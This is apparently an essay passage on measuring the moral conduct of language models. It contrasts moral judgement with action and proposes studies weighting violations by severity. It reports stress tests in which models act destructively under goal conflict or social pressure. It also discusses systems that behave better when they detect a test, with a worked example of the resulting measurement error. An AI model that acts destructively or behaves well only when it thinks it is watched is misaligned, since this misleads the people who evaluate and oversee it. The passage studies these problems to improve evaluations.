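A system can make the right moral judgement and still act wrongly. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, a user asks a chatbot to make a pornographic image of a former partner. The chatbot makes a moral judgement if it recognises that this is wrong, and a moral decision if it refuses. Most benchmarks for language models test only the judgement.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on models that act autonomously, reports that models that score well on moral judgement can act destructively when their goals conflict or they come under social pressure. The evidence comes from stress tests, some set in hypothetical companies, which show that a good score doesn't guarantee good conduct but don't measure how often high-scoring models behave badly in ordinary use.

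In the *Nature* paper that UAB describes, May and co-authors argue that proof of moral competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will behave reliably at scale. That is plausible if competence means more than giving the right answer, but researchers would still have to check the prediction against the model's later behaviour. They would also have to record which version they tested because, as Dennis and colleagues note, developers can change a model's weights, safety rules or hidden instructions without changing its name, so a score may be out of date within weeks.

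A system may behave well only because it recognises a test, which is a harder problem and the subject of Santos-Grueiro's proof. The size of the resulting error depends on how often the system detects signs of a test and how much those signs change its choices.

Suppose a system commits violations in 1% of decisions when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of test cases, its measured rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real cases, its rate in use is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.55%, about five times as high. A system with a constant rate of 4% would score worse on the test despite committing fewer violations in use. Adding more test cases would only make the estimate of 1.9% more precise. A test could also overstate the violation rate in use, if a system takes less care because it thinks the people in a scenario are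 fictional.

Researchers could run each case in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one that resembles ordinary use. If the system behaves differently, its score depends on those signs. If it behaves the same, the signs may not affect it, or it may have identified both versions as tests. Discarding every case in which the system mentions a test is not enough, because it may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. The remaining cases may also differ from the discarded ones in other ways.

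### Testing whether severity improves the score

The following study would test whether a severity-weighted score predicts people's overall verdict on a system better than the match rate does. Researchers would recruit three groups from the same stated population, such as adults in one country, and describe the system to every group as the same kind of AI.

The first group would judge individual decisions as right or wrong, and those judgements would be used to calculate the match rate. The second would rate how bad each violation is, with a blameless act at 0 and a curt reply at 1. The third would compare the complete records of two systems and say which behaved better overall. Keeping the groups separate prevents the severity ratings from influencing the overall verdicts.

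Some of the records would follow the example of A and B. Each would cover 100 decisions, list the violations and state that the other decisions were blameless. A would always have ten violations of severity 1, while B would have one violation of severity g, with g varying from 2 to 50. The match rate always ranks B higher, but as g rises, expected ethical loss and expected shortfall start to rank A higher, each at a different value of g.

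If most people switched to A when g was around 10, as expected ethical loss predicts, this would support adding up severities. A switch near 5, as expected shortfall over the worst 5% predicts, would suggest that people give extra weight to the worst violations. If people still preferred B at g = 50, the match rate would predict their verdicts better than either other measure.

A good result on one example could be luck, so the main test would use 100 new pairs of records. In every pair, one system would have the higher match rate and the other the lower expected ethical loss, because pairs on which the measures agree can't show which measure is better. The differences in loss should range from small to large, since a test that mostly compared killings with curt replies would be too easy for expected ethical loss, which is weighted by severity. Researchers would fix the formulas and the pairs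 before collecting any verdicts from the third group.

If the two measures were equally good, each would predict the majority's choice in about 50 pairs. Expected ethical loss would have to be right in at least 61 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. This calculation treats the pairs as independent, so no violation should appear in more than one of them. Each pair would also need enough judges to identify the majority's choice reliably. If 60% of the population preferred one system, a panel of 51 people would do so about 93% of the time. Even a perfect measure would match only 60% of individual verdicts on such a pair.

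Researchers should also shuffle the severity ratings among the violations and recalculate the scores. If the shuffled ratings predicted the verdicts just as well, asking people about severity would have added nothing. A vivid violation could also dominate people's memory of a record, regardless of how they judge it on reflection. Asking the same people again a week later, with the violations in a different order, would show how stable their verdicts are.

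In a second stage, researchers would calculate both scores for real systems from a test, then collect records of each system's ordinary use over the following months, with users' permission. New participants from the same population would compare these records without knowing which system produced them. Twenty systems would give 190 pairs, but each system would appear in 19 of them, so the evidence would be much weaker than 190 independent comparisons. If the severity-weighted score did better than the other score in the first stage but not in the second, it would describe how people weigh violations but would not help a buyer predict which system is likely to behave better.
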